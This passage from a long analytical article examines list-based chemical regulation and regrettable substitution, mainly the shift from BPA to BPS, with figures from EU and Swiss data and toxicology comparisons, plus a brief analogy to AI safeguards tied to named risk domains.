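# List-based chemical regulation, regrettable substitution and AI safeguards tied to named risk domains

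## What is a list-based rule, and when is a substitution regrettable?

Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical used in hard plastics, food can linings and till receipt coatings, and researchers have linked it to lower semen quality and effects on the immune system. As rules tightened and shoppers avoided it, manufacturers began selling "BPA-free" goods. These often contained bisphenol S, which has almost the same molecular shape but which the rules did not yet cover.

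*Regrettable substitution & the precautionary principle*, a background article from the Swiss foundation Food Packaging Forum, gives this switch as a possible example of regrettable substitution, which means replacing a hazardous substance with one that proves about as harmful or worse. Whether the switch fits that definition is a question for toxicology. Manufacturers could make the switch so easily because most of the rules were list-based.

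A list-based rule applies only to the items on a list. Regulators like lists because a customs officer or a purchasing manager can look up a substance by its registry number and know at once whether the rule applies. But if a chemist changes one group of atoms in a listed molecule, the result is legally a different substance and stays outside the rule until an authority gathers enough evidence to add it. A near-equivalent is an unlisted substance that does the same job as a listed one and may share its hazard.

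A class restriction closes that gap by covering every substance that fits a structural or hazard description, whether or not anybody has named it. The EU is evaluating a very large one for PFAS, the fluorinated compounds that make pans non-stick and jackets waterproof. *Simplification of EU Chemicals Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, describes the proposal as a general ban on the whole group, with specific exemptions. A legislature can also put a duty on every substance, for instance by making companies register everything they sell. Such a duty covers near-equivalents too, but a duty that applies to tens of thousands of substances is usually light.

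### Two laws that use lists in opposite ways

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, the main check applies to substances that are not on a list. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiled an Inventory of the chemicals already in commerce, and the first edition, in 1979, held about 62,000. Those chemicals could stay on the market without new safety testing. Anyone who wanted to make or import a substance not on the Inventory had to send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. Pesticides, drugs, cosmetics and food additives fall under other laws.

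EPA could require testing of the old chemicals or restrict them, but it rarely did. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and had banned or restricted only five chemicals or chemical groups. EPA's review of new substances was also limited. Companies did not have to test a substance before submitting a notice, and only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. If EPA did not act before the review period ended, companies could begin production.

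A firm that switched from one Inventory chemical to another, such as bisphenol S, normally had nothing to file, however little anyone knew about the replacement. If it had instead invented a new and perhaps safer molecule, it had to file and wait.

Congress rewrote much of the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, through the Lautenberg Act. EPA must now reach a finding on each new substance before a company may start making it, whereas before, a company could proceed if the agency did not act. EPA must also prioritize existing chemicals, keep at least twenty high-priority risk evaluations going at a time, and finish each within three years, or three and a half with an extension. It no longer has to show that a restriction is the least burdensome one that would be adequate, a requirement that led a court to overturn most of its asbestos ban in 1991. When EPA decides whether to ban a use,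 it has to consider whether a feasible and safer alternative will be available.

The Inventory still exists and now has more than 86,000 entries, roughly half of them in active commerce. Even if only one active chemical in twenty needed a full evaluation, completing those evaluations at the minimum pace of twenty every three years would take about three centuries.

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, instead requires anyone who makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply information on its hazards. Chemicals already on the market had until 2018 to comply, but they got no permanent exemption of the American kind. In principle, this should reveal the hazards of a near-equivalent before anyone switches to it. *Options for improved implementation, enforcement, and modernization of REACH* (2026), from the European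 Environmental Bureau (EEB), argues that it does not, because companies still put substances on the market without the necessary hazard information and over half of registration dossiers have gone five years without an update. The EEB is a federation of environmental organisations with a clear interest in stricter law, but its figure on dossier updates would be fairly hard to distort.

The heavier duties under REACH depend on lists. A substance can go on the Candidate List, which identifies "substances of very high concern", if it meets at least one of the criteria in Article 57 of the law:

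- (a) to (c): it causes cancer, damages genes or harms reproduction, with evidence strong enough for category 1A (mostly from humans) or 1B (mostly from animals);
- (d): it is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that it breaks down slowly, builds up in living things and does harm there;
- (e): it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, in which case nobody has to prove toxicity as well;
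- (f): it gives rise to an equivalent level of concern, which authorities judge case by case.

Point (f) is the flexible one, and authorities have used it for hormone-disrupting chemicals, among others. ECHA published the first Candidate List in October 2008 with 15 substances (ECHA, 2008). By February 4, 2026, it had 253 entries, according to *ECHA expands Candidate List to 253 SVHCs* (2026), a bulletin from the testing company SGS. One of the two additions that day was the solvent n-hexane, which EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights* describes as the first substance to qualify under point (f) for toxicity to nerves. The other was bisphenol AF, a fluorinated relative of bisphenol A, which needed its own entry because the one for bisphenol A did not cover it.

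That is growth of about fourteen entries a year. The Food Packaging Forum counts over 12,000 chemicals available for use in food-contact materials alone. Comparing these numbers somewhat understates the list's coverage, since some entries cover groups of chemicals, as Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances of very* (2026) points out. The bisphenol AF entry includes the compound's salts, for example, so the line between a list and a class is not perfectly sharp. Most of the 12,000 may also be harmless. But authorities have to show that a substance is hazardous before they can list it, and they have far more substances to examine than they can get to.

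Putting a substance on the Candidate List does not ban it either. Suppliers must pass on safety information and, if an article contains more than 0.1 percent of the substance by weight, tell any consumer who asks. CHEM Trust's *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026) reports that 23 substances on the list are still legal in plastics that touch food. They are legal because they are also on the Union List, a separate list of ingredients permitted in food-contact plastics. The EU's food safety agency compared the two lists and concluded that only one of the 23 permissions, for melamine, needed a fresh review. CHEM Trust, a campaigning charity, thinks none of the 23 should be in food packaging.

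A substance on the Candidate List may be banned later. ECHA picks priority substances from that list and recommends them for the authorisation list, and the European Commission decides which to add. After a "sunset date", nobody may use a substance on the authorisation list unless the use is exempt or a company holds an authorisation for it. Defra, the British environment ministry, describes the same mechanism in UK REACH. Separately, the EU can add a substance to the restriction annex, with conditions that range from handling precautions to a near-total ban.

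Both lists have grown far more slowly than planned. According to the EEB paper, the authorisation list has 59 substances against a target of 1,400, and the EU adopts 2.5 restrictions a year against a target of 11. The Commission's own count gives a similar rate. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports that count as 11 restrictions since 2022, with six more in the final stages.

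### Two senses of "regrettable"

In the strict sense, a substitution is regrettable when the substitute turns out to be at least as harmful as the original. This is judged in hindsight. When a firm makes the switch, it usually knows the original's hazard but has very little data on the substitute, and "no evidence of harm" may only mean that nobody has looked. The substitute does not have to be chemically similar to the original. The Food Packaging Forum cites a 2022 OECD report on what paper-packaging makers use in place of long-chain PFAS. Some of the replacements were short-chain PFAS and some came from different chemical families, and for most of them the hazard data were poor or not public.

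In a weaker sense, a substitution is regrettable if the firm passed up a safer option. Suppose a workshop replaces a toxic degreaser with one that does half the damage, when hot water and detergent would have cleaned the parts just as well. This switch is regrettable only in the weaker sense, because the new degreaser still does less damage than the old one.

The weaker test depends on what "available" means, which is disputed. An alternative may cost more, work less well, or suit one factory and not another. The EEB paper calls on the Commission to make clear that an alternative can count even if it is not available to the particular applicant and does not perform equally well. Industry applicants have an interest in the opposite reading. A count of regrettable substitutions will be higher under the weaker test, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

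### Omission, displacement and net harm

Critics of list-based rules often run together three claims that need different evidence.

An omission is a harm that the list does not cover and that would exist without the list. For example, any hazards among the untested chemicals on the first TSCA Inventory existed before 1976, and Congress failed to deal with them.

Displacement is a harm that arises or grows in an unlisted area because a listed one was restricted. That causal link is hard to establish. Sales of a near-equivalent may rise after a restriction because they were already rising, or because of something other than the law. In the bisphenol case, the Food Packaging Forum credits consumer pressure as well as regulation, so even a clear switch from bisphenol A to bisphenol S would not show that a legal list caused all of it.

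The strongest claim is net harm, meaning that total harm ends up higher than it would have been without any restriction. The EEB paper comes close to this claim when it blames case-by-case regulation for swaps to "equally hazardous" alternatives that leave the risk unchanged. In the 1991 asbestos case, an American court held that once someone produces credible evidence that the probable substitutes are toxic, EPA has to weigh their harm against that of the original. EPA had conceded that many of the likely substitutes for asbestos were themselves carcinogens.

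The claims also imply different remedies. If the problem is omission, regulators can lengthen the list. If it is displacement, they have reason to restrict the near-equivalents at the same time as the target. If the restriction would cause net harm, they have reason not to impose it, at least until a better substitute exists.

A short formula keeps displacement and net harm apart. Suppose people use a substance *U* times a year and each use does harm *h*, so that the original harm is *U* × *h*. A restriction then ends that use completely. A fraction *d* of it, the displaced share, moves to a substitute, while the rest disappears because people do without. Each use of the substitute does *r* times the harm of the original, where *r* is the relative harm. The harm afterwards is *d* × *U* × *r* × *h*, and dividing by the original harm gives:

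**share of the original harm that remains = *d* × *r***

If, to use invented numbers, 80 percent of the use moves to a substitute half as harmful, the harm that remains is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the original. The restriction has removed 60 percent of the harm and was well worth having despite the displacement. If the substitute is 1.25 times as harmful, the result is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and nothing has been gained. The switch is regrettable in the strict sense if the result is 1 or above, and above 1 there is net harm. The formula leaves out omissions because they are the same before and after the restriction.

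For a single product that changes over entirely, *d* is 1, and the test is whether the substitute is at least as harmful as the original. Across a whole market, total harm can fall even when the substitute is worse. If 60 percent of the use moves to a substitute 1.2 times as harmful and the rest stops, 72 percent of the original harm remains.

The formula is crude. It assumes that harm is proportional to use, which is false for substances that are harmless below some dose. A "use" must mean a job done, such as lining one can, rather than a kilogram of substance, because a substitute that works poorly may be applied more thickly. If users switch to several substitutes, the total is the sum of *d* × *r* for each one. The biggest problem is that nobody knows *r* when the decision is made. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and *r* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.6. On average, harm falls to 81 percent of its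 original level, but there is an even chance that it rises to 144 percent.

Some safeguards on artificial intelligence have the same structure. A named risk domain is a category of AI risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, that a developer's policy or a law lists and attaches duties to. The developer tests a model's abilities in that domain and adds protections if they pass a set level. One example is a separate model that screens requests on the subject and blocks some of them. Harms outside the named domains may get neither the tests nor the protections. These harms may be omissions, which would exist whatever the list contained. They may instead be displacement, if a blocked user turns to an unlisted kind of harm or to another company's model, or if training a model out of one named failure makes an unnamed one more common. For blocked misuse, *d* would be the share that moves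 elsewhere and *r* the harm it does there relative to the harm it would have done in the listed domain. There would again be net harm only if *d* × *r* exceeded 1.

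## What happened after bisphenol A was restricted?

BPA has three main uses (Rogers, *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?*, 2021). Manufacturers link its molecules into chains to make polycarbonate, a hard plastic used for water bottles, sunglasses and medical equipment. They also make epoxy resins from it, which line food tins and water pipes to keep the metal from corroding. Finally, they coat thermal paper with it, which is used for till receipts. Thermal paper also carries a dye that starts out invisible, and BPA was the traditional developer, the chemical that makes the dye show when the printer heats it.

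Most people take in BPA mainly through food and drink, because small amounts leach into them from plastics and can linings. Exposure from receipts matters most for cashiers. The BPA in a receipt's thermal paper is a loose powder rather than part of a plastic. *Skin Absorption of Bisphenol A and Its Alternatives in Thermal Paper* (Reale, Vernez and Hopf, 2020) cites earlier measurements in which a little over one microgram came off on each dry finger. Damp or greasy fingers pick up much more.

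Bisphenol A (BPA) caused little concern until 1993, when researchers published evidence that it leaches from polycarbonate and makes cells in a dish respond as they would to estrogen. Researchers later found changes in the prostates of mice whose mothers had received about a tenth of the accepted daily limit. Canada acted first, banning BPA from baby bottles in 2008. Its expert panel had concluded that BPA from food packaging was unlikely to harm anyone, including newborns, but the government still wanted exposure to be as low as reasonably possible.

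The EU banned BPA from baby bottles in 2011, and France banned it from all food-contact materials from January 2015, according to HBM4EU, a European project that measured chemicals in people's bodies. In 2014, France proposed an EU rule on thermal paper because of the risk to cashiers, and the European Commission adopted it in December 2016. Since January 2, 2020, nobody may sell thermal paper in the EU that contains 0.02 percent BPA or more by weight, but the rule doesn't cover any other developer, the chemical that reacts with the dye to make print appear.

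Throughout this period, scientists disagreed about how harmful BPA is at everyday doses. In 2012 three US agencies started a joint project, CLARITY-BPA, to settle the question. They gave rats from a single colony between 2.5 and 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, then sent tissues to government and university laboratories without revealing which dose each animal had received. The government scientists found little consistent evidence of harm, while university groups reported effects at the lowest dose. Rogers, who sides with the university groups, points out that in a pilot study even the untreated rats had BPA in their blood, which would have made it harder to compare them with the treated rats.

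In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority lowered its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A (BPA), the amount a person could take in every day for life without appreciable risk. The limit fell by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms (Geffroy, Christophe and colleagues, 2026, *An Integrated Approach Combining Regulatory Tests in tg(cyp19a1b:GFP) Zebrafish Embryos*). The authority had earlier estimated that an average adult takes in 0.129 micrograms per kilogram a day from food, which was 3 percent of the old limit and is about 645 times the new one. In 2024 the EU banned BPA in food-contact materials.

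### Thermal paper in the EU

The best evidence on what replaced BPA comes from receipts, because the Commission asked ECHA to track that market. ECHA's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020), the last of four surveys, covers 2014 to 2019, so its measurements end just before the ban took effect. The table shows kilotonnes of paper by chemical developer, including bisphenol S (BPS).

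| | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 247 | 237 | 237 | 136 | 0 |
| BPS | 64 | 75 | 104 | 187 | 307 |
| Other developers | 115 | 141 | 150 | 154 | 199 |
| Total | 427 | 452 | 491 | 477 | 506 |

In 2019 alone, the tonnage of paper made with BPA fell by 43 percent (101 kilotonnes), while that of paper made with BPS rose by 80 percent (83 kilotonnes). Paper made with all other developers combined rose by less than 4 kilotonnes. Manufacturers used about 13 kilograms of either chemical per tonne of paper, so they were not using more BPS to compensate for a weaker developer.

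Dividing 83 by 101 gives 0.82, a rough estimate of the displaced share, *d*. BPS paper had already grown by 13 to 16 kilotonnes a year in 2017 and 2018, so some of the 2019 increase might have happened without the restriction, although the earlier growth may have been preparation for the expected ban. The whole market also shrank in 2019. The European Thermal Paper Association, whose members supply about 65 percent of the market, attributed the decline to the restriction, overstocking the year before and a dye shortage.

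The figures for the association's members are the most reliable, because those firms reported their own sales by developer. Their sales of BPA paper fell by 106 kilotonnes and their sales of BPS paper rose by 79, a similar pattern. The import figures are less reliable because ECHA knew the tonnage of most imports but not the developer. For those imports, it assumed that 90 percent of paper from the United States, Japan and South Korea contained BPS and that 90 percent from China and India contained BPA. It used the same shares for every year, so the import figures could not show any switch by foreign producers.

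The 2022 column is a projection. ECHA started from the 2019 market, assumed that three quarters of the remaining BPA paper would switch to BPS and one quarter to other developers, and let the total grow by 2 percent a year. Assuming that all of it would switch to BPS gave 343 kilotonnes of BPS paper instead of 307. The trade association thought the three-quarters version more likely because BPS was cheap and available. ECHA's main conclusion, that BPS paper would increase almost fivefold between 2014 and 2022, depends on this projection. The increase from 2014 to 2019 was a little under threefold.

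### Switzerland banned both

Switzerland banned both BPA and BPS in thermal paper from 2020. To evaluate the ban, Demierre, Reinhard and colleagues tested receipts, tickets and similar papers in three rounds (*Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS*, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, 2023). The sample sizes and the middle round appear in a summary by the Swiss federal health office, *Wirksamkeit des 2020 eingeführten Verbots von BPA und BPS in Thermopapier* (Bundesamt für Gesundheit, 2023).

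| Share of samples | 2013–14 (129 papers) | 2019 (185) | 2021 (194) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 82.2% | 48.6% | 10.8% |
| BPS | 3.1% | 14.6% | 19.1% |
| Pergafast 201 | 7.8% | 30.8% | 60.3% |

The most common developer in Swiss receipts is now Pergafast 201, which is not a bisphenol. BPS still rose to about a fifth of the samples, although it was illegal by then. Most of that rise came before the ban, and the later increase from 14.6 to 19.1 percent could be due to chance because the samples were small. The survey also counted pieces of paper rather than tonnes, so its percentages are not market shares as ECHA defines them.

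The illegal paper came mostly from small shops, hotels and restaurants. All the big retail chains and most pharmacies had changed over. The health office suggests that small businesses were still using up old rolls because they had sold so little during the pandemic, or that they bought from dealers in the EU, where BPS paper was legal. The first explanation is plausible because the office's *Verwendung von Thermopapier mit BPA/BPS in der Schweiz* (2020) had extended the deadline for using up old stock for this reason.

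In the EU, BPS took most of the market share that BPA lost. The different result in Switzerland suggests that the scope of a ban affects which substitute replaces the banned chemical. But scope may not explain all of the difference, because the two markets already differed in 2014. Pergafast 201 already had some of the Swiss market and BPS was rare there, while BPS had 15 percent of the EU market.

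It is also too early to call Pergafast 201 a safe choice. The Swiss health office considers it less hazardous than either bisphenol. But according to ECHA's survey, it is toxic to aquatic life, and the EU had queued it for evaluation as a potential hormone disruptor. Reale and colleagues note that the US Environmental Protection Agency rated it a high hazard for developmental toxicity. It does seem to stay out of the body when people touch it, since Reale and colleagues could not find a measurable amount passing through human skin.

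### When regulators reached bisphenol S

The authorities had anticipated the switch to BPS. ECHA's risk assessment committee had warned in its opinion on BPA that BPS was suspected of causing many of the same health effects. The Swiss health office, in *Alternatives au BPA dans les papiers thermiques*, advised against replacing BPA with BPS or bisphenol F (BPF), because laboratory tests had found similar hormonal activity in all three. The EU put BPS in its queue for evaluation in 2014, the same year France proposed restricting BPA in receipts.

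Suspicion was not enough to act on, so Belgium, which carried out the evaluation, had to ask the companies that had registered BPS for more tests. In 2019 Belgium proposed classifying BPS as toxic to reproduction in category 1B, which is one of the grounds for adding a substance to the Candidate List. ECHA added BPS to that list in January 2023, six years after BPA. By then BPS had been the leading developer in EU thermal paper for about four years.

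California added bisphenol S (BPS) to its Proposition 65 list in 2023, on the ground that it harms female reproduction. Businesses have had to warn people about significant exposures since December 29, 2024, according to UL Solutions' *California's OEHHA Mandates Warning Requirement for BPS Effective December 29, 2024* (2024). The listing does not ban BPS. Germany has proposed restricting several bisphenols as a group.

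### Bisphenols in urine

Changes in how much BPA and its substitutes people absorb should appear in their urine. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data* combined 29 European studies of women aged 24 to 52, with samples from about 2000 onward. Over the whole period, BPA fell significantly and its substitute BPS rose significantly, both in the typical woman and in the most exposed tenth. The typical level of BPF, another substitute, rose until about 2015 and then dropped.

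These trends are less certain than the word "significant" suggests. The early studies came from publications with no information on whether their laboratories were comparable. Each data point was also entered up to ten times to give larger studies more weight, which tends to make a trend look more certain than 29 studies can support. Still, the direction of the trends fits the market data.

BPS levels were initially low. HBM4EU describes a French survey of 1,400 people between 2014 and 2016 in which BPA levels were about five times those of BPS and nearly nine times those of BPF. Some recent populations had a different pattern. *Disentangling the Multifactorial Influences on Diabetes Risk Among Rural Communities* found BPS in every participant and no detectable BPA in 51 percent of them. But *Biomonitoring of bisphenol A, S, and F in urine samples from children* found BPA and BPS in only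 some of its Finnish participants, aged three to six, and BPF in none. The body clears BPA within hours, so a single sample mostly reflects what a person ate or touched that day.

### Are the substitutes less hazardous?

The best-known comparison is *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015). The reviewers searched two databases for every study of the physiological effects of BPS or BPF up to June 2014 and found 1,370 candidates, of which 32 qualified. Twenty-five used only cells or other laboratory preparations, and seven used living animals. The reviewers checked the animal studies for bias with 14 questions and rated all of them moderate or better. They did not grade the cell studies for quality.

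Seventeen of the studies had tested a substitute and BPA side by side. In a typical test, researchers add the chemical to cells that multiply or light up when their estrogen receptors are activated, and measure how much it takes to produce a response. The ratio of the substitute's potency to BPA's in the same study averaged 1.07 for BPF and 0.32 for BPS, so on average BPF was about as potent as BPA and BPS was about a third as potent.

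The individual ratios vary widely around the averages. For BPF they range from 0.10 to 4.83, and three high results pull the mean up. Thirteen of the 17 ratios are below 1, and the median is 0.64. For BPS they range from 0.01 to 0.90, with a median of about 0.22. The review's conclusion that both substitutes "are as hormonally active as BPA" is reasonable for the BPF average but overstated for BPS.

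The few animal studies suggest that the effects also occur in living animals. Rats injected with BPS grew heavier uteruses, as they would after a dose of estrogen, and zebrafish living in water with low concentrations of BPS laid fewer eggs. One cell study in the review also found that BPS and BPF raised levels of progesterone, another sex hormone, while BPA did not. A substitute can therefore have a stronger effect than the original on something few people had thought to measure, even if it is weaker on the effect that made the original notorious.

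Geffroy and colleagues have since compared BPA with ten substitutes in live zebrafish embryos carrying an added gene that makes part of the brain glow green in response to estrogens. Eight of the substitutes were more potent than BPA, including BPF, which was about 2.4 times as potent, and the newly listed bisphenol AF, which was 13 times as potent. BPS was far weaker, reaching half its maximum effect at 62.7 milligrams per litre, compared with 0.98 for BPA.

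Results in fish do not carry over directly to humans either. Geffroy and colleagues also tested the chemicals on cells with a zebrafish estrogen receptor and found BPF twice as potent as BPA. An earlier study had found BPF less than half as potent as BPA in cells with a human version of the receptor.

### Why potency in a dish is not harm in a person

A cell test measures what a chemical does once it reaches the cell. In a person, the chemical must first enter the blood and remain active after passing through the liver, which converts BPA into an inactive form. Rochester and Bolden acknowledge that nobody knows whether a compound half as potent in a cell test would have half the effect in the body.

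How much BPS gets into the body depends heavily on whether it is touched or swallowed. Reale and colleagues put each developer, in water, on skin that surgeons had removed from patients' abdomens and measured how much passed through in 24 hours. About 25 percent of the BPA did, but only 0.4 percent of the BPS. *Are BPA Substitutes as Obesogenic as BPA?* cites an experiment in piglets in which the order reversed when the chemicals were swallowed, with 57 percent of the BPS reaching the general bloodstream in active form, compared with 0.5 percent of the BPA. An estimate for swallowed BPS in humans is similar, at 62 percent.

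Multiplying the average cell potency of BPS by these absorption ratios suggests that BPS would have about 0.005 times the effect of the same amount of BPA through the skin, and about 36 times the effect when swallowed. The estimate for swallowing depends heavily on the choice of animal. The European Food Safety Authority's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023) describes an experiment on ewes in which about 3 percent of swallowed BPA became available to the body. Using that figure reduces the estimate from 36 to between 5 and 6. These are rough calculations and can't replace a risk assessment, but even the lower estimate for swallowed BPS is several times the effect of BPA.

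In the skin experiment, 73 percent of the BPS was still on the skin's surface or in the chamber above it after 24 hours, where the researchers could rinse it off. When BPS from receipts stays on a cashier's fingers, some of it could get onto food and be swallowed.

Direct evidence in people is limited. *Urinary Bisphenols and Obesity Prevalence Among U.S. Children and Adolescents* found that obesity was somewhat more common among children with more BPS in their urine (odds ratio 1.16, 95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.32), but found no such link for BPA. BPS may not be the cause, because children who eat a lot of packaged food may both swallow more BPS and gain more weight. Gherman Lencu, Gerdanovics and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates*, reviewed the evidence on fertility and found the human studies too mixed and too dependent on observation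 to establish causes. They also warn against assuming that BPS and BPF are safer than BPA.

### Putting numbers into the formula

The share of the original harm that remains is *d* × *r*, where *d* is the displaced share and *r* is the relative harm. Suppose *d* is 0.8, close to the ratio in ECHA's 2019 figures, and estrogenic potency stands in for *r*.

| Substitute and test | *r* | *d* × *r* |
|---|---|---|
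| BPS, mean of cell tests (Rochester and Bolden) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| BPS, zebrafish embryos (Geffroy and colleagues) | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| BPF, mean of cell tests (Rochester and Bolden) | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| BPF, median of the same tests | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| BPF, zebrafish embryos (Geffroy and colleagues) | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Averaged across the cell tests, a switch from BPA to BPS leaves about a quarter of the original estrogenic effect, and a switch to BPF leaves 86 percent. BPF is slightly more potent than BPA on this average, but the total still falls because only four-fifths of the use switches to BPF, while the rest goes elsewhere or stops. For BPF, that four-fifths share (0.8) is purely an assumption, since ECHA's survey does not track can linings.

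The table leaves out absorption, every effect other than estrogenic activity, harm to wildlife outside the laboratory, and any harm from the developers that took the other fifth. It also treats effects as proportional to dose, which many endocrinologists dispute for hormone-like chemicals.

Even so, the case is good evidence of displacement. In the last year before the ban, the use of BPS in EU thermal paper grew by roughly as much as the use of BPA fell, and ECHA concluded that the restriction had caused the switch. However, part of the BPS problem was that regulation had left out a substance already in use. The EU market already held 64 kilotonnes of BPS paper in 2014, before the thermal paper rule existed, so the rule cannot be blamed for any harm from that paper.

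Net harm is much harder to establish. It looks unlikely for receipts as long as skin contact is the main route of exposure, because so little BPS passes through the skin. It is a real possibility for food packaging, given how much more swallowed BPS reaches the blood, but settling the question would require data on how much BPS has replaced BPA in packaging and how much of it migrates into food.

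## How common is regrettable substitution, and what produces it?

Bisphenol A is the standard example of regrettable substitution, but there are others. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, list switches in five areas: from bisphenol A to its relatives, from brominated flame retardants to organophosphate ones, from long-chain PFAS to shorter or modified ones, and away from two chlorinated solvents, methylene chloride and trichloroethylene. Chesnutt raised the same concern in 1988, in *The market responses to the government regulation of chlorinated solvents*, pointing out that users of a regulated chemical can move to other chemicals. He recommended that regulators count the harm from those chemicals before deciding what to restrict.

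Nobody knows what share of chemical substitutions are regrettable. The known cases are more useful for explaining why regrettable substitution happens than for estimating how often it does.

### PFAS

Regrettable substitution has recurred most often in the PFAS family. Manufacturers have made PFAS since the 1940s. Roughly 10,000 exist, and industry makes and uses more than 1,400 of them. The two most notorious, PFOS and PFOA, have chains of eight carbon atoms. The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006. The Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on long-lasting pollutants, added PFOS in 2009 and PFOA in 2019.

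PFHxS, one of the substances that replaced PFOS, differs from it only in having a carbon chain two atoms shorter. The Stockholm Convention banned PFHxS in 2022, 13 years after acting on PFOS.

Manufacturers reasonably moved from long-chain PFAS to short-chain compounds such as GenX, a processing aid for making non-stick coatings, because longer chains usually go with higher toxicity and more build-up along the food chain. But in *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain*, which describes this pattern, Morales-Grahl, Hilz and Gore (2024) conclude that the newer compounds may be no safer, and they single out GenX for its effects on brain development. Some replacements break down into the kind of chemical they were meant to replace. According to *From Buildings to the Environment*, manufacturers introduced the coating ingredient 6:2 diPAP as a safer alternative to long-chain PFAS, but it breaks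 down into persistent perfluorinated acids, the group to which PFOA belongs.

The most authoritative statement that regrettable substitution is a pattern comes from the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (November 2026). The auditors found that restricting one PFAS in the EU takes five years on average, and that firms often respond to a restriction by switching to another PFAS already on the market. This finding doesn't give a rate, but it comes from auditors rather than campaigners, and their explanation matches what campaigners have said for years. EU law is supposed to follow the principle of "no data, no market", under which a firm may not sell a chemical without supplying information on its hazards. The auditors say this principle has largely remained theoretical for PFAS.

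A manufacturer that starts switching to a closely related PFAS when the authorities open a file can finish within five years, before the restriction takes effect. The authorities then have to build a new case with less data than they had for the first.

### Flame retardants, plasticisers and solvents

Polybrominated diphenyl ethers are flame retardants used in furniture foam and electronics. American producers stopped making them under a voluntary agreement with the government. *Project TENDR*, a consensus statement on chemicals that may harm the developing brain, reports that the producers switched to other halogenated compounds and to organophosphates. Many of these resemble known neurotoxic chemicals, and nobody had adequately assessed their effects on brain development. Since the agreement was voluntary, the case also shows that substitution can happen without a legal ban, as long as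 everybody knows which substance is the target.

In Europe, manufacturers replaced the PBDE decaBDE with DBDPE, which has a very similar structure. Both molecules have two carbon rings with five bromine atoms each, but the rings are joined by an oxygen atom in decaBDE and by two carbon atoms in DBDPE. DBDPE is now on the EU's Candidate List as very persistent and very bioaccumulative, as European Recycling Platform's *EU REACH* (2026) reports. *From Buildings to the Environment* describes two successive replacements among flame retardants for buildings, from brominated compounds to the organophosphate TCEP and then to a related compound, TCPP, which now raises concerns about its own hazards and its spread in the environment.

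Phthalates soften PVC, the plastic in flooring, medical tubing and many toys. The United States has banned eight of them from children's products. *Project TENDR* reports that industry replaced banned phthalates in those products with new ones of similar structure, which researchers then began investigating for effects on hormones. Other manufacturers switched to softeners that are not phthalates, and the results look better.

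The solvent case went wrong fastest. In the late 1990s, firms using methylene chloride or trichloroethylene, both known or suspected to cause cancer, increasingly switched to 1-bromopropane, which worked in the same equipment. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* says that reports of severe nerve damage among workers emerged within months. Dosunmu and colleagues identify another regrettable substitution, from trichloroethylene to n-hexane, which is now on the Candidate List because it is toxic to nerves.

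The strength of the evidence varies across these families. Doctors saw workers injured by 1-bromopropane. Authorities have established that DBDPE persists and accumulates, which is enough for listing. The complaint in *Project TENDR* was that many of the organophosphates had not been properly tested. An untested substance may prove worse than its predecessor or much better, so it is premature to count it as a regrettable substitution in the strict sense.

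### Failures are easier to find than successes

Toxicologists write papers about a replacement chemical that paralyses someone, but rarely about a factory that switches from a toxic solvent to soapy water without harm. A list of published cases will therefore overrepresent failures.

Selective publication can make regrettable substitution look much more common than it is. In a hypothetical example, firms make 100 substitutions, of which 20 are regrettable. Researchers write up half of the regrettable ones but only one in twenty of the successful ones, so the literature contains ten regrettable substitutions and four successes. A reader who assumes these cases are representative will conclude that 71 percent of substitutions are regrettable, when the true figure is 20 percent.

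Another error makes regrettable substitution look rarer than it is. A case enters the literature only after someone has studied the substitute, and substitutes are less studied than the chemicals they replace. Bisphenol S was on the market for years before the authorities had the evidence to list it. Some of today's apparent successes are probably regrettable substitutions that nobody has studied yet. It is hard to say which of the two errors is bigger, and any percentage for chemicals as a whole would be a guess.

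Toxicology reviews can't show how many firms switched to something harmless, because a harmless replacement gives toxicologists little to study. Morales-Grahl and colleagues, for instance, searched for studies of newer bisphenols, PFAS and phthalates and excluded those that examined only the older chemicals. That is a sensible way to learn what the newer chemicals do.

### What firms do after a substance is listed

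A better approach is to start from the listed substances and follow all of them, whatever happens next. Several groups have done this using Nordic registers, which record how much of each hazardous chemical firms make and import.

ECHA's *Causal impacts of the REACH Authorisation process on the use of substances* (2021) is the most careful attempt to estimate these impacts. It covers 97 hazardous substances in Sweden from 1992 to 2016. By the end of that period, all 97 were on the Candidate List and 36 had moved on to the authorisation list. The study compares the volumes of those 36 with a weighted combination of the other substances' volumes that had followed the same path before the move. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between the two afterwards.

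The authorisation listing reduced volumes by an average of 41 percent, with a wide 90 percent interval of 3 to 64 percent. The result is only narrowly statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.042 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. ECHA calls the finding strong, which seems overstated.

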